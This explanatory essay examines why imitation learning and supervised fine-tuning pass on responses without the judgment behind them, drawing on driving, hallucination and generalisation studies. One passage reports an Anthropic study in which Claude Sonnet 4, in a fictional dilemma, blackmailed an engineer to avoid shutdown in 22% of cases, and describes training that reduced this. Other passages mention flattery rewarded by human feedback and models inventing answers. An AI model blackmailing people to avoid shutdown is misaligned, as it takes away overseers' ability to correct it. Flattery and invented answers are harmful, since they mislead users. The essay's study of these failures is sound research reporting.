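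The model should ask how the patient looks, but the transcripts don't contain that question because the physician could see the patient and had no reason to ask. Clinicians who know a patient also have less need to ask questions, which may be another reason the models trained on clinicians' real replies asked patients so few.

One remedy is to give the physician only the transcript, so that expert and learner have the same information. Gao thinks this is hard to do thoroughly because people take so much for granted, and the model's output doesn't show when something is missing. Comparisons need the same precaution, because a physician who saw the patient might approve of a reply that sends them home, while one with only the transcript would prefer a reply that asks for more information.

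### The wrong cue

A learner can also pick the wrong cue when the right one is visible. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive from recordings of a person driving. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard hidden. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The first model learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking starts. The second model learns to respond to pedestrians.

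De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that found the same pattern. A model that also saw the car's recent path was better at predicting what the expert did in recordings it hadn't trained on. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance of a model without that information and had nearly twice as many collisions. Testing the two models only on recordings would therefore have favoured the worse driver.

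This is still a problem for robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a shortcut that exactly solves the imitation problem, so no amount of data removes it. According to the paper, each version of the problem has needed its own fix or costly expert help during training.

De Haan and colleagues train a model that can act on different guesses about which cues matter. They then either let it drive on each guess to see which works best, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the guesses disagree most. Asking the expert in this way is like showing the accountancy partner two letters that differ in only one feature. *GABRIL* (2025) directs the model's attention using a recording of where the expert looked. That could be especially useful for tacit judgment, because experts don't have to explain what they noticed. The chick sexer who circled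 the right spot in each picture gave similar help.

### Learning to guess

Experts may also know facts that the learner doesn't. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that imitation then teaches a model to make things up. In an example reported by The Decoder, a model is trained to answer *Solo* when asked for the name of the film about Han Solo. If the model has already learned about the film, this trains it to report what it has learned, but if it hasn't, this trains it to give a name anyway. In an essay expanding on the talk, Yoav Goldberg (2023) points out that developers can't simply leave out questions about facts the model hasn't learned, because they don't know which facts those are.

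Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether learning unfamiliar facts harms a language model. They sorted factual questions by how reliably a Google model could already answer them, then trained copies of the model on different groups. A copy fully trained on facts the original had never got right correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions the original had answered reliably, compared with 98.4% for a copy trained on familiar facts. Stopping the training on unfamiliar facts early avoided most of the damage, leaving accuracy at 95.6%, because the model learned those facts more slowly than familiar ones.

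But the damage may not come from learning to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reasoned that if it did, all unfamiliar facts should be about equally harmful. They taught models that invented places were in real countries. Accuracy on facts the model had known fell by 39 percentage points when the places had a million names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", but never by more than four when they had random codes. New facts seem to interfere mainly with similar old ones.

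Neither study measured whether the model guessed more often when it didn't know the answer, which is the most direct prediction of Schulman's argument. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes more relevant evidence from Kang and others. When they asked fine-tuned models unfamiliar questions, the models' answers resembled the answers to unfamiliar questions in the training data. If those answers were confident, the models would presumably be confident too, but demonstrations that admitted ignorance could teach caution.

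Schulman's proposal was to use demonstrations to teach a model how to express doubt, then use reinforcement learning to teach it when. Goldberg suggests high scores for correct answers, lower ones for declining to answer and strongly negative ones for mistakes. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −2. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile when

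$$p - 2(1-p) > 0$$

which means when $p$ is above two thirds. If a wrong answer scores −9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

Both scoring schemes rank the three responses in the same order, so error-free comparisons between the responses can't show how sure the model needs to be. Schulman similarly criticized the reward model OpenAI was using, which was trained on rankings, for giving no effective signal of how much better one answer was than another. The partner's letters don't show the threshold either if the partner always knows the answer. Whether human feedback reduces made-up answers overall "remains debated", according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026).

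### When the rules change

A learner that has picked up the judgment behind a response should adapt when circumstances change. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this with two tasks. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use directions such as "left". The prompt stated the current rule each time.

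Chu and colleagues first gave an 11-billion-parameter model some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning. These are the results under the new rules, as the share of card games solved or navigation steps correct:

| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
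| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The reward came from a program that checked whether each answer was correct, not from comparisons between answers. The study therefore shows the value of practice with a reliable check, but not the value of choices by a person who may be wrong or easily impressed. Reinforcement learning also depended on the initial SFT, which taught the model to answer in a usable format.

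*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of SFT's failure to the training data. The researchers used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After training on puzzles with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a model failed every puzzle where it was told to use numbers instead. But when the researchers gave it the new instructions and secretly still accepted the old words, it solved 93%. It had learned to solve the puzzle but ignored the instruction, because the instruction had never changed during training.

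They then varied the names of the commands, added worked reasoning to the demonstrations, or did both. One model's results on Sokoban were:

| Training | Original puzzles | Numbers as commands | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| Reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 40% |
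| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varying the commands taught the model to read the instruction, and adding reasoning helped with harder puzzles. With both, supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test. If all the partner's letters go to clients who want a phone call, the junior can't learn from those letters to check whether a client wants one.

Chu and colleagues' comparison may have been unfair to SFT in another way. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually gets several attempts at each problem to learn from, whereas SFT often gets one solution. They trained a model on maths problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. When SFT got as many attempts as reinforcement learning (about 138,000, including wrong ones), it generalised about as well. With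 the best mix of sources, it did better.

That mix took 90% of its examples from a version of the same model already trained with reinforcement learning, and 10% from a stronger model. The stronger model's examples were less useful on their own, apparently because they were less like what the learner would write. Larger sets also included more of the rare methods for solving a problem, and models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often on new tasks.

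Together, the replies show that the problem isn't built into SFT. But in both studies, the best demonstrations came wholly or mostly from models trained with reinforcement learning, so those models had already found good solutions through practice before SFT passed them on. A human expert's answers may be more like the stronger model's, good but unlike anything the learner would write. The tasks also had answers that a program could check, unlike a task such as writing a letter to an anxious client.

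### Adding the reasons

If imitation copies a response without the reasons for it, an obvious remedy is to include the reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

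The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. This lowered the model's rate of giving in, but only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about ethics and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant also resisted in these transcripts, but it discussed its values and explained its choice more often. Training on the best set of these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

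Training on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the text. This result matters more than the others because the examples were unlike the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour, while training on test-like dilemmas had not produced a general improvement. The advice worked well only after Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

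This is good evidence that bare demonstrations of good behaviour can teach surprisingly little. It's less clear that the reasons made the difference, because the instructions and rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, but their impression is that principles and demonstrations work best together. In the maths tutoring study, too, novices who saw only bare examples did worst.

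In another experiment, Anthropic trained two models on identical demonstrations of cheese preferences, after each had read documents giving different reasons for those preferences. Each model then applied the values in its own documents to unrelated subjects, such as art and transport. The one that had read about pro-American values later endorsed more pro-American political opinions. The demonstrations were compatible with either set of values, just as the partner's offer of a phone call could reflect a professional norm or a personal liking for phone calls.

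Reasons help only with judgment that someone can express. Anthropic had written its principles down, and a model could apply them to each example. An accountancy partner who can't say why a letter feels wrong can't give the junior a reason. The partner may still be able to point to the sentence that feels wrong, which would tell the junior more than the finished letter does.

### Practising with a demonstration as a guide

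Another remedy is to let the learner act and then ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner got into. DAgger, a method from robotics that de Haan and colleagues discuss, works this way. The accountant's junior would start a letter, and the partner would continue from wherever it went wrong. The junior would get the practice that surgical trainees missed when they mostly watched.

DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time. In their tests, de Haan and colleagues needed orders of magnitude fewer questions when they asked only about situations where different guesses about the right cue would lead to different actions.

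Newer methods for language models can reuse existing demonstrations. Kaplan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Shenfeld and others that uses two copies of a model, only one of which is given an expert's demonstration. The other copy writes an answer, and training moves its word choices towards those the first copy would have made. It is therefore trained on its own writing, guided by the demonstration, and doesn't have to reproduce the expert's wording. This might avoid the trouble Bilibili's researchers had when they trained a model to prefer refusals written by people.

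Goldberg suggested a simpler method in 2023, in which one model writes an answer and another checks whether it means the same as the expert's. If the expert offered a phone call, the first model could get full marks for offering one too, even if it signed off differently. But this method would also penalise a good idea that the expert hadn't thought of.

Keeping a model close to its own way of answering can also protect what it knows. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model. The model learned new facts nearly as well as it did without the penalty, and its accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 percentage points rather than 15. With ordinary instruction data, accuracy fell by 1.7 points rather than 7.4, and the answers were at least as good.

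### Can comparisons avoid the problem?

The crowd workers who overrated the ChatGPT imitators made pairwise comparisons. A model trained on their choices would have learned to sound confident and use lists. Gudibande and colleagues warn that people without expertise or much time to check can easily mistake a confident style for a correct answer. Schulman made the same point about human feedback, which rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

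Nathan Lambert, who has written a book on training from human feedback, recalls that by 2023 the method itself had a reputation as "just style transfer", meaning that it changed the length, tone and use of bullet points in replies without adding ability. Lambert rejects that description, but lists flattery among the method's failures. People judging replies to their own questions may prefer to hear that they are right.

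Comparisons can also exaggerate a bias, as they did with headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. A slight preference for longer or more flattering answers could grow the same way if nobody compared new drafts during training. SFT can exaggerate biases too, but experts' own letters may contain little flattery to exaggerate.

Reward models can inherit these preferences. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without the long reasoning got the highest score for its chat answers, even though it solved only 17% of the contest problems, compared with 66% for the model trained on full reasoning. The reward model scored chat answers rather than maths, so its scores weren't necessarily wrong, but developers who relied on them would have picked the weaker reasoner. Kutasov and colleagues also tried using Anthropic's preference model to select examples of good behaviour. That worked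 even less well than selecting transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation, apparently because the preference model was itself bad at evaluating such situations.

Comparisons have one advantage here, which is that they can show an expert the learner's own mistakes. If a model has learned to invent an amount due, the mistake will appear in its drafts but not in the partner's letters. The partner still has to look up the figure, and the model has to produce another draft that gets it right or flags it for checking. If the two drafts have the same length, layout and tone, the partner's choice is much more likely to teach the model about the amount than about the manner.
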